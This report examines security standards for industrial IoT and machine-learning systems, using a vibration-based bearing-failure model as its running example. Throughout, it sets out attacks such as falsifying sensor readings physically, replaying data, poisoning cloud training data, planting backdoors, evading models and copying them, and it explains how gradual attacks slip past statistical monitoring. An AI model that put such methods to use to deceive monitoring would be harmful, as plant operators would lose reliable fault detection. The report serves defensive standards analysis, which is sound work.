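In the definitions that ISO/IEC adopts, data origin authentication confirms that data came from the claimed source, and integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authorisation. Both properties concern what happened to a message after the sensor created it. The formula for the tag doesn't include the motor's actual vibration, so the gateway's check can't depend on it. A sensor that holds the right key can produce a valid tag for a reading of 2.0 mm/s whether the motor is vibrating at 2.0 or 6.0 mm/s.

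An attacker can exploit this without touching any software. Soft padding under the sensor absorbs some of the vibration, and sound at the right frequency can make some accelerometers register movement that isn't happening. The attacker could also move the sensor to a healthy motor nearby. A tamper-resistant module that erases its keys when opened wouldn't react to any of these attacks, because none of them requires opening it.

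Malicious software on the node has the same effect. Control Global's trade press article *Why wireless sensor networks need robust cybersecurity* warns that compromised nodes can cause inaccurate readings or disrupt a whole network. It adds that even isolated networks are not safe, because insiders and infected devices can bring an attack inside.

The freshness check stops an outsider from replaying old messages, but an attacker who controls the sensor can put last week's values into new messages with new counters and valid tags. Erba and colleagues' replay attack works on the values, so the check wouldn't detect it if the attacker controlled the devices sending the messages. Stuxnet also ran on the plant's own controllers and could falsify readings there, so a check on the radio link would not have helped.

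A plant therefore needs other evidence that a reading is true. In a dense network of temperature sensors, neighbouring nodes measure nearly the same thing, so a server can take the median and ignore a few false readings. But a motor may have only one vibration sensor, and a recent fault may not yet affect its temperature or electric current, so the server may have nothing to check the vibration reading against.

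The plant can also test the sensor by having the controller vary the motor's speed slightly at random times. The monitoring software then checks that the vibration changes to match. Researchers call this physical watermarking. It exposes simple replay attacks, since old readings don't contain the new variations, and it may also reveal a sensor that someone has moved to another motor.

The dairy's sensor limits the method in practice because it records frames of about 0.3 seconds. A spectrum from such a short frame separates frequencies only if they are at least about 3.3 hertz apart, so the motor's speed would have to change by about 200 revolutions per minute to show up clearly as a shift in its main frequency. With a two-second recording, a change of 30 revolutions per minute would be enough. The method also fails against an attacker who knows the current speed and can calculate what a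 healthy motor would produce at that speed.

### Beyond the radio link

Message protection could help secure the historian, where an intruder might delete the records of a past failure before the next training run. If the historian stored each reading with its original tag and counter, an edited value would no longer match its tag. If a sensor reported every 30 seconds, deleting three weeks of its readings would leave a gap of 60,480 in the counter. An investigator could see that data was missing, but not whether an attacker or a broken radio was responsible.

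Most systems would need changes to do this. ISO/IEC 29180 describes hop-to-hop security, in which each device protects the next link, as well as security at the application layer. With only hop-to-hop protection, the gateway removes the sensor's tag and adds its own, so an intruder on the gateway can change the reading between those two steps. Protection from sensor to server prevents that. But Boadu and colleagues' gateway sends only the average of every ten normal readings, and the sensors produce no tag for that average.

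A message authentication code has another weakness as evidence, because the same key both creates and checks tags. An intruder who steals that key from the server could rewrite the whole archive and give every false reading a valid tag. With digital signatures, the server holds only a public key, which checks signatures but can't create them. ISO/IEC's objection that nodes are too weak for public-key cryptography is out of date for many devices. Bluetooth, which the dairy's sensor uses, has supported elliptic-curve key agreement for small devices since 2014.

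Signing readings that were false from the start could even do harm, because a signed archive looks more trustworthy and a developer might train on it with less suspicion.

Copying the model is further from the standard's subject. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from collecting radio traffic to train a substitute model, but it does not stop a customer from sending the model thousands of queries or a thief from copying the model file from a gateway. Protecting that file requires access control, disk encryption and secure key storage on the gateway, and ISO/IEC 29180 largely assumes that the gateway is secure.

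### What later standards add

Newer standards cover the gateway and the devices' own software in more detail. ITU-T's *Security framework for the internet of things based on the gateway model* (X.1361, 2018) analyses threats to sensors, gateways, networks and platforms separately. ITU-T's *Security requirements for Internet of things devices and gateways* (X.1352, 2022) sets detailed requirements for authentication, which a gateway with a blank password would presumably fail, and for cryptography, data security, the device platform and physical security.

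ISO and IEC have since published ISO/IEC 27400 (2022), which gives guidelines on risks, principles and controls for the security and privacy of IoT systems. ISO/IEC 27402 (2023) sets baseline requirements for devices, including requirements for software updates and for handling reported vulnerabilities. Updates matter because an attacker who takes over a sensor through a software flaw can also use its keys.

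These documents would make it harder to turn a sensor or gateway into a source of false readings, but they deal mainly with whether the device is genuine, up to date and under its owner's control. X.1352's physical security requirements come closest to covering someone who manipulates the sensor by hand, although a sealed casing protects the electronics and not the contact between the sensor and the motor.

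### Use in factories, and a fair objection

Evidence that factories use ISO/IEC 29180 is hard to find. ISO/IEC and ITU-T record when they approved, corrected and confirmed the text, but their catalogues don't name any plants or sensor makers that follow it. The 2024 confirmation shows only that ISO and IEC decided to keep the text. Companies can follow a standard without announcing it, so its actual use is unknown.

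A plant probably gets most of its sensor security from the products it buys. Control Global reports that the consortia behind wireless sensor networks have been adding security to their installation guidelines and to future products. WirelessHART, a widely used radio protocol for process plants, has its own encryption, message authentication and key management, and so does Bluetooth. An engineer who uses either protocol can get many of the functions in ISO/IEC 29180 without reading the standard. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, is a more obvious starting point for the plant as a whole.

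ISO/IEC 29180 was not written to secure machine-learning models, which answers most of the criticism that it misses threats such as model poisoning. ITU-T approved the text before research on adversarial examples for neural networks expanded rapidly, and a telecommunications committee had no reason to regulate how a server interprets sensor readings. ITU-T has since addressed AI separately, in its 2022 guidelines on managing the security of AI technology.

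The narrow scope also makes the requirements easier to test. A laboratory can check whether a gateway rejects a message with a wrong tag or an old counter, and two competent laboratories should reach the same result. No comparable test exists for a model's resistance to adaptive attacks. These checks also help protect the model, because an attacker has to compromise a sensor or gateway, or go to the machine in person, instead of sending false readings from a nearby car park.

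A buyer may mistake secure data for true data. If a supplier truthfully advertises that its system encrypts and authenticates every reading from sensor to cloud, a plant manager might conclude that nobody can deceive the model. ISO/IEC 29180 doesn't support that conclusion, but it also doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that a sensor attached to a motor is measuring that motor.

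## IEC 62443 and government guidance on AI in industrial control

IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It covers a whole plant, including its controllers, servers, software and suppliers, and divides the security work among the companies involved, whereas ISO/IEC 29180 protects messages within a sensor network. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, develops the series jointly with an IEC committee. ISA includes networked sensors and diagnostic systems in the series' scope, so the series applies to a system that predicts bearing failures.

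### Zones, conduits and security levels

A plant that follows the series begins by dividing itself up. As IEC explains, Part 3-2 covers how to assess risks, group equipment into zones and define the links between zones, called conduits. A firewall or similar device can control each conduit, so that an intruder in the office network can't go straight to a motor controller. Zones follow risk, while the Purdue levels follow function, so two devices on the same Purdue level may belong to different zones. The motor's plant might divide its equipment like this:

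| Zone | Equipment | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Machine monitoring | Vibration sensor, gateway that runs the model | Readings out, new models in |
| Control | Motor controller, engineering workstation | Speed data out, operators' commands in |
| Site operations | Historian, operators' screens | Readings and speed data in, commands and training data out |
| Cloud | Data store, training scripts, model registry | Training data in, new models out |

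The owner then gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. The levels are qualitative, as Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* explains, and they depend on the kind of attack the zone should withstand:

- Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, such as a technician connecting to the wrong device.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple tools, few resources and general skills.
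- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources.
- Level 4 protects against similar attacks by people with extensive resources and strong motivation, such as a foreign intelligence service.

An owner can also set a separate level for each of the series' seven foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. For the gateway, the owner might choose level 3 for integrity, because a false reading could hide a failing bearing, but only level 1 for confidentiality, because vibration data seems harmless. That confidentiality level may be too low, because an eavesdropper can use the data to train a substitute model and practise evasion attacks on it.

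These levels describe how hard equipment is to break into, which doesn't reliably indicate how hard a model is to deceive. A visitor with a piece of foam can falsify a sensor's readings even if its gateway meets level 4. The series includes a tamper-resistance requirement for components, but ISA notes that the series doesn't specifically address physical security.

### Owners, service providers and suppliers

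Under the series, three kinds of company share responsibility for security. According to *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a guide from ISAGCA, an industry alliance set up by ISA, the asset owner (the company that runs the plant) assesses the risks, defines the zones and sets their target levels. Service providers install and maintain the system. Product suppliers develop the components and keep them secure.

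Part 2-1 of IEC 62443 covers the owner's security programme, and Part 2-4 covers service providers' work. Part 3-3 sets requirements for complete systems, Part 4-1 for how suppliers develop products, and Part 4-2 for components.

A machine-learning model doesn't fit neatly into this division. If the plant buys a gateway with a finished model inside, the supplier is responsible for developing it securely. If an outside firm retrains the model every month on the plant's data, that firm looks more like a maintenance provider, though it is in effect making a new product each time. If the plant's own engineers retrain the model, the owner has become a developer. Part 4-1 applies to whoever develops and maintains a product but not to its user, so a plant that retrains a purchased model could reasonably argue that it has to comply or that it doesn't.

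The contract between the supplier and the plant can name who checks the training data, who approves each new model and who can withdraw it. Without such a clause, the supplier may assume the plant has checked its own readings, while the plant assumes the supplier would have noticed anything odd.

### How a cloud-trained model crosses the boundary

In the system that Boadu and colleagues built, a script uploads each new model to cloud storage, and the gateway fetches it. A firewall that blocks every incoming connection would still let the model through, because the gateway opens the connection. The traffic looks like an ordinary download, but the new model changes how the plant decides whether a bearing is failing.

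A conduit can protect the model's download to the gateway well, but a valid signature doesn't show what the model learned. An attacker who can write to the cloud data store can therefore influence the gateway without sending anything to the plant, because the plant's own training process produces a correctly signed model from the poisoned data.

This also undermines the target levels. If the owner gives the machine-monitoring zone level 3 and the cloud zone level 1, the gateway runs a model that someone with simple tools could have corrupted, however well the gateway is protected. The owner could raise the cloud zone's target, train the model on site, or test every new model inside the plant before installing it. Testing helps only if it would detect the corruption, which is doubtful for a backdoor.

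Some plants use a one-way link, which lets data leave but physically prevents anything from coming back in. It would protect the motor controller from an intruder in the cloud, but it would also stop new models from reaching the gateway. Someone would have to bring them in by another route, such as a memory stick or a separate server that holds each file for inspection. That takes longer, but staff can use the time to compare the old and new models on the same recorded failures.

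*Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC PAS 62443-1-6), published in December 2025, is a 35-page specification that applies the existing IEC 62443 series to the IIoT. It is intended for plant owners who, according to IEC, wonder where to start with the series. Its recommendations cover zone and conduit boundaries, each of the seven foundational requirements, and contracts for cloud services. A plant owner could use it to decide who secures the cloud store and who may connect to the gateway. It has a chapter on cloud functions but no chapter or subsection on training data or machine-learning models.

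### No requirements for models so far

The series is undergoing extensive revision. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed seven recent publications in the series and eleven in progress as of May 2026. Belliardi is the secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series but was giving personal views. None of the 18 titles mentions AI or machine learning, though a revised part could still include a clause on models under its old title.

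Two European drafts from March 2026 provide better evidence. They amend Parts 4-1 and 4-2 to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. SIST, the Slovenian standards body, published the draft on components as *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026). Its scope, list of requirements and new definitions don't mention machine learning. SIST's companion draft on product development adds a practice for managing security risks but has no clause specifically on AI. Comments on both drafts closed on 5 June 2026.

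Many of the general requirements still help protect a model. The table applies some of those in Part 4-2 to the motor.

| Requirement in Part 4-2 | Attack that it hinders | Related attack that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Software and information integrity | Someone swaps the model file on the gateway | The developer signs a model trained on poisoned data |
| Control of mobile code | A model file runs hidden malware when it loads | The model's parameters contain a backdoor |
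| Input validation | A sensor reports an impossible vibration level | Each reading changes slightly but stays in its normal range |
| Authorisation and audit records | An outsider edits the historian | A hijacked sensor sends false values from the start |
| Information confidentiality | A thief reads the model file from a stolen gateway | A customer copies the model through its answers |

The requirement on mobile code arguably applies to some model files. The draft defines mobile code as code from an external source that can run without explicit installation, and gives serialised Java objects as one example. These model files are serialised Python objects, which can run code in much the same way.

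Part 4-1 requires developers to identify threats to their product, design against them and test the result, whatever technology is involved. A developer who lists evasion as a threat would then have to address it, which is probably the best argument that the series already covers AI. But two suppliers could both follow the process even if one tried a single fixed attack and the other hired specialists to attack the model for a month. A defence that stops a fixed attack may still fail against an adaptive one, as Arunkumar and colleagues found with turbofan forecasts.

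The component draft would make ordinary security tests more consistent. It adds acceptance criteria for its requirements and an evaluation method, and it distinguishes between "check", which means making a simple comparison, and "examine", which means analysing the evidence using the evaluator's expertise. An evaluator can check whether a gateway rejects a model with an invalid signature, but must examine whether a model resists an attacker who knows its defences, and the result of that examination may depend on who does it.

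The draft also redefines "security level". The 2019 edition of Part 4-2 called it a measure of confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities, while the draft calls it a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". The new definition is more modest and better matches what an assessor can confirm. It also makes it harder for a supplier to present a gateway's certificate as evidence that the model inside is free from weaknesses.

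### What nine security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies issued guidance that directly addresses AI in operational technology (OT). It is intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. For the motor, a fixed vibration limit might be enough. Such a limit has its own weaknesses, but it has no training data for an attacker to poison. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) recommends using AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

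Much of the agencies' advice on data concerns access. They advise owners to know where their training data is stored, keep it under their control, and manage who can view or change it. Owners should also find out how vendors use the data, especially if the vendors work remotely or abroad. The agencies warn that collecting plant data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. They consider network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information particularly valuable because these stay useful for years, unlike most sensor readings.

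The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the plant's network. Where data must go to a business network, they favour one-way transfers and audited staging areas. These measures would keep an intruder in the cloud away from the motor controller, but they do not address the risks from a model sent back to the plant. The agencies also tell owners to protect data from deliberate and accidental poisoning, but do not explain how to recognise it.

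The advice on vendors is more specific. A plant should negotiate contracts that require vendors to:

- explain which AI features a product contains and where its models are hosted
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the product
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- follow the plant's policy on how they may store and use its data
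- let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions

The reporting duty could matter most for model security. Vendors' vulnerability notices usually concern software flaws, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. A supplier who discovers that a small, steady change in vibration readings hides bearing failures from its model may not consider this a software flaw, and so may not tell customers. A contract based on the agencies' advice would require the supplier to tell them.

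A software bill of materials helps less. The agencies note that its minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software. It would list the machine-learning libraries a product uses, but not necessarily which plant's data trained the model. A group of G7 cybersecurity agencies has discussed additional entries for AI.

### Testing, oversight and fallback

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on separate equipment, then in a more realistic setup that includes real hardware, and only then in production. They also recommend regular red teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find weaknesses, and threat models that include adversarial inputs and data poisoning. A supplier who did all this would probably find the crudest problems. But CISA and its partners tell owners to move on after "sufficient testing" without specifying what result would count as sufficient.

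Some of the advice conflicts. The agencies want owners to avoid exposing production data in test environments, yet a plant with few recorded bearing failures may have no other realistic test data. The plant could remove names and locations, but the vibration pattern that makes the data useful may also reveal how the plant operates.

The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, and they are more cautious about AI that controls equipment than about AI that only gives recommendations. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. That warning doesn't apply to a small bearing model, but the motor's operators would benefit from the agencies' suggestion to train staff to verify AI outputs with other sensors or their own senses. For example, a mechanic can check the motor without relying on the gateway's readings by putting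 a hand on the housing.

In the agencies' example of a predictive-maintenance system, the AI can read plant data but can't change it. Operators log its inputs and outputs and use statistical process control to look for unusual predictions. This would probably catch a sudden jump in a forecast, but it would be less useful against the gradual attacks that Arunkumar and colleagues tested, which keep each forecast close to the one before.

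An attack may not show up in performance figures either. The agencies advise owners to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 monitored bearings are failing in a given month. If the model detects 91% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, it will raise about 15 alarms, roughly ten of them false. An attacker who hides one failing bearing lowers the number of alarms by one, which looks like ordinary variation.

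Owners should also decide when to stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies suggest setting a threshold, such as a minimum acceptable level of performance. For the motor, falling back could mean using a fixed vibration limit and replacing bearings on a schedule. But a performance threshold works only if operators know that the model is performing badly. When an attack hides a fault, the model's record shows no errors until the bearing fails.

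Regular independent inspections would limit the damage. If a bearing typically fails 60 days after the first detectable fault, and a mechanic measures its vibration with a handheld instrument every 30 days, the attacker can hide the fault for at most about 30 days before someone has a chance to find it. The inspections cost money that predictive maintenance was supposed to save, but the plant could reserve them for machines whose failure would be dangerous or very expensive.

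The guidance sets no measurable level of robustness. In its fictional generator example, the only safety or security requirement with a numerical limit is that data collection should not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. Another requirement is that false alarms should be "rare", with no figure given. The guidance is voluntary, and a supplier can't obtain a certificate for following it.

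### Is AI just another kind of software?

Experts disagree about how much of this needs new standards. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, argued that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI if organisations get guidance on how to apply them. The report focused on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, which cover information security, and ISO 9001, which covers quality management.

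Data poisoning is one of their examples. Existing quality standards already cover data manipulation, although they don't use the word "poisoning". Guidance could explain that poisoning is a form of manipulation and that the same controls apply, at least in part. For the motor, that would mean restricting access to the historian, recording each change and reviewing the data before training. These measures would make it harder to delete the record of a past bearing failure.

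Bezombes and colleagues did not claim that this was enough. They concluded that general standards can only partly reduce the risks, and they gave several reasons:

- ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation, while the right security measures depend on the particular system.
- Organisations can't easily trace data and AI components through their whole life, especially when these come from many sources.
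- A small change in a model's input can cause a large change in its output, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.
- Standards lacked adequate metrics and testing procedures for machine learning.
- Research on adversarial examples and poisoning was still too immature to standardise fully.

The first objection applies less to IEC 62443 than to the standards they focused on, because IEC 62443 sets requirements for individual systems and components as well as for organisations. The objections about sensitivity and testing still apply. A component requirement can specify how a gateway should verify a signature, but the series has no equivalent for how a bearing model should respond to slightly altered readings.

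They also found no standard that adequately described the skills needed to audit, test or certify the cybersecurity of AI systems. An auditor who knows industrial networks may recognise a badly configured firewall but be unable to tell whether an adversarial test used a strong attack.

ENISA was more cautious about retraining than the nine agencies. It warned that poisoning is easy when a system learns continuously from data collected during use, because the data's quality is very difficult to check in real time. It said high-risk systems would need continuous validation and perhaps continuous certification, which were still research problems. CISA and its partners instead advise owners to keep updating models with new plant data to reduce errors. Both concerns are valid, because a model that never changes becomes less accurate as the motor ages, but each retraining gives an attacker another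 chance to poison it.

The debate has changed since 2023, partly because standards bodies have written AI-specific documents such as ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090. Supporters of existing industrial standards still have confidence in them. When ISA (2025) announced a position paper on industrial AI, it said that frameworks such as IEC 62443 have a key role in keeping AI systems secure and reliable. ISA helps write that series, so its support is to be expected, and having a key role doesn't make the frameworks sufficient. The nine agencies similarly advise owners to bring AI into their existing security programmes and to cover AI-specific threats there.

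Belliardi is more doubtful, arguing that AI security only partly overlaps with conventional security and that factories need both. AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current standards. A supplier can often fix a software flaw by patching one component, but correcting a model's behaviour may require new data and retraining, and the new model may then behave differently in other situations.

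Some of Belliardi's other concerns apply more to AI agents than to the motor. One is that the same input may produce different outputs, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. A random forest that classifies vibration readings gives the same answer every time, so investigators can reproduce its mistake from saved copies of the readings and the model.

Standards work on AI is further ahead in functional safety than in cybersecurity. IEC's safety experts and a joint ISO/IEC committee on AI have published a technical report on AI in safety systems and are drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a three-part standard with requirements, guidance and examples. Belliardi considers cybersecurity standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI more urgent but less advanced, and describes testing as "still in its infancy".

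Bezombes and colleagues recommended building sector-specific standards on top of general ones where a sector needs them. For factories, that could mean a new part of IEC 62443 on machine-learning models, or additions to Parts 3-3 and 4-2. Belliardi's overview lists a temporary IEC group on AI in industrial automation that could prepare this work, but it lists no project for a new part. The revisions under way would at least provide a place for such material, since the component draft defines a security test module as a test with a stated aim, method and acceptance criteria. To write a module for the motor's model, IEC's experts would first have to agree on the acceptance criteria.

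## ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090

Two recent standards deal specifically with AI security. ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems, many of them worded with "shall". ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to attacks on AI, followed on 14 October 2026.

### From a British code to a European Standard

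EN 304 223 grew out of British policy. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines on developing AI securely, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, based a voluntary code on these guidelines. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT proposed handing the code to an international standards body for further development.

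According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the consultation drew 123 responses. Of these, 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it, and respondents mainly asked for more guidance on implementing the code. DSIT therefore commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write an implementation guide. DSIT announced in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code and the guide would go to ETSI.

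ETSI published its version, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It contains 13 principles and 72 provisions across five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life (ETSI, 2025). A formal European approval process that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 turned the specification into a European Standard. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

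Although EN 304 223 is called a European Standard, it is voluntary, and following it brings no presumption of compliance with any law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support the EU's AI Act.

### Developers, operators and data custodians

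ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns each principle to certain roles. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator puts it into service or maintains it, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One company can hold several roles.

These definitions establish who has the developer's duties for a model, which IEC 62443 leaves open. If a supplier sells the plant a gateway with a finished bearing model, the supplier is the developer and the plant is the operator. If the plant's engineers later retrain the model on their own vibration data, they have adapted it, so the plant also becomes a developer and takes on those duties.

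The standard is less clear about which models it covers. Its scope "includes" systems that use deep neural networks, and its definition of a machine learning model is broad enough to cover a random forest like the one on Boadu and colleagues' gateway. But when ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it described the scope as AI systems that incorporate deep neural networks. A supplier of decision trees could use that description to argue that the standard doesn't apply to its product.

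### "Shall" and "should"

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a supplier can ignore and still claim to comply. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". The recommendations are concentrated in the principles on testing and monitoring, which matter most for resisting attack. Seven of the ten provisions under those principles are only recommendations.

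The table gives the wording of the main provisions for the motor and the evidence that an assessor would need.

| Subject | Wording in EN 304 223 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Systems shall be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Attack test |
| Training data | Developers, operators and custodians "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" | Documents for the existence of checks; attack test for their effect |
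| Model integrity | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" | Comparison of the hash with the file |
| Test before release | Developers shall ensure that models "have been tested as part of a security assessment process" | Test records |
| Independent testers | Operators and developers "should use independent security testers" | Contract and test report |
| Test after a major update | Developers "should" treat the update as a new model and test it again | Test records |
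| Logs | Operators "shall log system and user actions" | The logs |
| Review of logs | Operators "should analyse their logs" for anomalies, including signs of poisoning | Records of reviews; attack test for their effect |

An assessor can check most of the requirements by reading documents or inspecting the system. The documents include staff training records, the list of assets, the recovery plan and the published policy on reporting vulnerabilities. The model file's hash is the easiest to check, because anyone with the file can recalculate it in seconds, and changing one threshold in one decision tree will change the hash.

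ETSI requires models to withstand attacks. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and counts data poisoning as one type. It doesn't specify how large the changes may be, how much the attacker knows or how often the model must still be right. Read literally, the provision requires a model to withstand every attack. No supplier could show that, because testing can't rule out a stronger attack. ETSI can't have meant this, because it warns in another provision that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations apply controls.

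A supplier will therefore probably read "withstand" as "take reasonable precautions against". ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which grew out of Sotiropoulos's work, supports that reading. For this provision, it suggests modelling the threats, choosing controls, documenting them and linking each control to a test case. A supplier could do all of that for the bearing model and report that the model detected 30% of failures under attack, and nothing in the standard would make that result a fail.

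### Awkward fits in a factory

Some provisions seem to have been written with chatbots or office software in mind. One allows non-public training data to exist only in training and development environments, but a factory's training data comes from the historian database, which operators use every day to run the plant. A sensible assessor would apply the rule only to the copy that engineers extract for training, but the original records would then fall outside the separation that the rule is supposed to provide.

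The rules on where data came from are strictest for material from public sources, such as web pages, because someone may have poisoned it. Developers shall document how they obtained this material. For private data, such as vibration records from another customer's pumps, they shall keep an audit trail covering the life of each dataset. They should, but need not, list the data's sources in their documentation and give that documentation to the operator, so the plant that relies on the model may never learn whose data it was trained on.

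The provision on hashes covers "model components", but it isn't clear whether that includes the small rescaling file that Boadu and colleagues ship with their model. Computing a hash requires no secret key, so an intruder who can write to the storage bucket could replace both the model and its hash. The buyer therefore needs to receive the hash through a separate channel.

A company that decommissions a model must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details, which can conflict with the needs of an investigation. If a plant treated every monthly retraining as the end of the previous model, it would destroy the evidence investigators need to find out whether someone had poisoned that model. Other provisions favor keeping old versions, since they require version control and recommend that operators be able to restore a known good state. A plant could satisfy both by keeping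 old versions in a locked archive for, say, two years before it counts them as decommissioned.

Logging has a simpler weakness. Operators must keep logs, but the standard only recommends that anyone read them.

The standard covers changes to settings better. It requires developers and operators to reassess the security risks whenever someone adds or changes a configuration option. That would presumably include a change to the 30-cycle labelling period in Boadu and colleagues' training script.

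### The guide, and the missing certificates

The implementation guide works through four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot, one that detects fraud, one that sells access to a large language model, and one that releases such a model openly. None of them runs a factory. The fraud detector comes closest, because it also sorts incoming data into normal and suspicious, and several of its measures carry over to the motor:

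- The developer logs every change to datasets and models. For critical systems, ETSI suggests storage that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit old ones, so an intruder who deleted a past bearing failure from the training set couldn't also delete the trace.
- An alarm goes off if model parameters change outside the normal release process, for example because someone edits the file on the gateway.
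- Testers try evasion attacks before release, perhaps with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of published attacks.
- The developer tells the operator where the model is weak.

The guide illustrates the last point with a detector that rejects fewer evasion attempts when the payment goes to a shop the customer has used before. The motor model might similarly miss more altered readings when the pump runs at low load. A plant could then have a mechanic check lightly loaded pumps by hand.

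The guide sets no pass mark for any of these tests, and ETSI places methods for verifying conformity outside its scope. Those methods are left to TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 cites for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. TS 104 216 was still in development when the EN came out, according to techUK's January 2026 notice, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until it was finished, two laboratories assessing the same bearing model would each have had to decide what "withstand" means.

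No certificate under EN 304 223 appears to have been made public by December 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British standards body BSI introduced AI assurance schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management. These schemes would offer a supplier of vibration monitors little that addresses attacks on its model.

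Even a good certificate would go out of date quickly. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) explains that a certificate identifies the version and configuration an assessor evaluated but doesn't show whether the product is secure today. If a supplier retrained a bearing model every month, its certificate would still be valid, but for a version no longer in use. In January, ETSI (2026) launched a separate specification, TS 104 008, for automated conformity assessment that continues as an AI system changes. Such an assessment could repeat a robustness test after each retraining, but someone would first have to choose the test and the required result.

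### ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to attacks

The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, SC 27, began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and took four years to finish it. ISO/IEC (2026) describe its aim as informing organisations about the consequences of AI-specific threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. The standard applies to companies and public bodies of any size that develop or use AI.

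*ISO/IEC 27090* (IsecT, 2026), a commentary on the standard, lists at least a dozen threats. Of these, data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and model stealing could all affect the motor. Membership inference and model inversion reveal facts about the training data. That matters most when the data concerns people, although a competitor might learn something about how a plant runs. Prompt injection and output injection mainly concern systems built around language models, so they pose little threat to a random forest that uses vibration data.

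Each threat gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and limit it. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets they affect. Another covers federated learning, which would interest companies that want to pool their scarce failure records, as four engine operators do in Mitra and colleagues' simulation. An engineer can learn from a page that poisoning exists and what kinds of defence to look up, but a page is too short to help them choose between Krum and a trimmed mean.

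IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. Both matter in a factory, where people with accounts on the data historian can corrupt the training data on purpose or by mistake.

ISO's summary of the final ISO/IEC 27090 describes it as providing guidance. The 2025 draft had "guidance" in its title (ISO/IEC, 2025), but the final title omits it, which might lead a buyer to expect requirements.

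ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so products can't be certified to it. To refuse a certificate, an auditor has to point to something the company was required to do and didn't. Suppose a guide recommends comparing new training data with older data, and a supplier decides against it because the pump has a new motor. Even if that decision is wrong, the supplier hasn't broken a requirement. A plant manager who sees a product advertised as "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" should ask what the certificate covers.

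The answer may be ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. Suprema, a South Korean maker of access control systems, was certified under it in July 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, explains that the audit covers a company's policies, risk controls and oversight of AI, not the performance of its products. A certified supplier could use ISO/IEC 27090 to choose its defences, and an auditor could confirm that it had a process for choosing them, but the bearing model might still fail the first serious attack.

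### The case for a common baseline

Supporters of EN 304 223 argue that buyers and sellers first need to agree on basic precautions, an argument that doesn't depend on the standard measuring robustness. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, calls the EN "a shared, practical baseline". *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, describes a workshop whose participants also wanted expectations on AI security to be consistent.

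This approach makes sense because researchers can't yet offer a reliable pass mark for resistance to attack, and waiting for one would leave plants with nothing in the meantime. Most known attacks on factories exploit ordinary weaknesses, which access controls, asset lists and recovery plans address directly. Small firms can also get the text for free, unlike most ISO and IEC standards.

A baseline might eventually also help produce the missing pass mark. If hundreds of suppliers tested their models and kept the results, a committee could see what level of resistance good products reach. But the standard only recommends that developers share their findings with operators, not that anyone publish them, so the results could easily stay in the suppliers' files.

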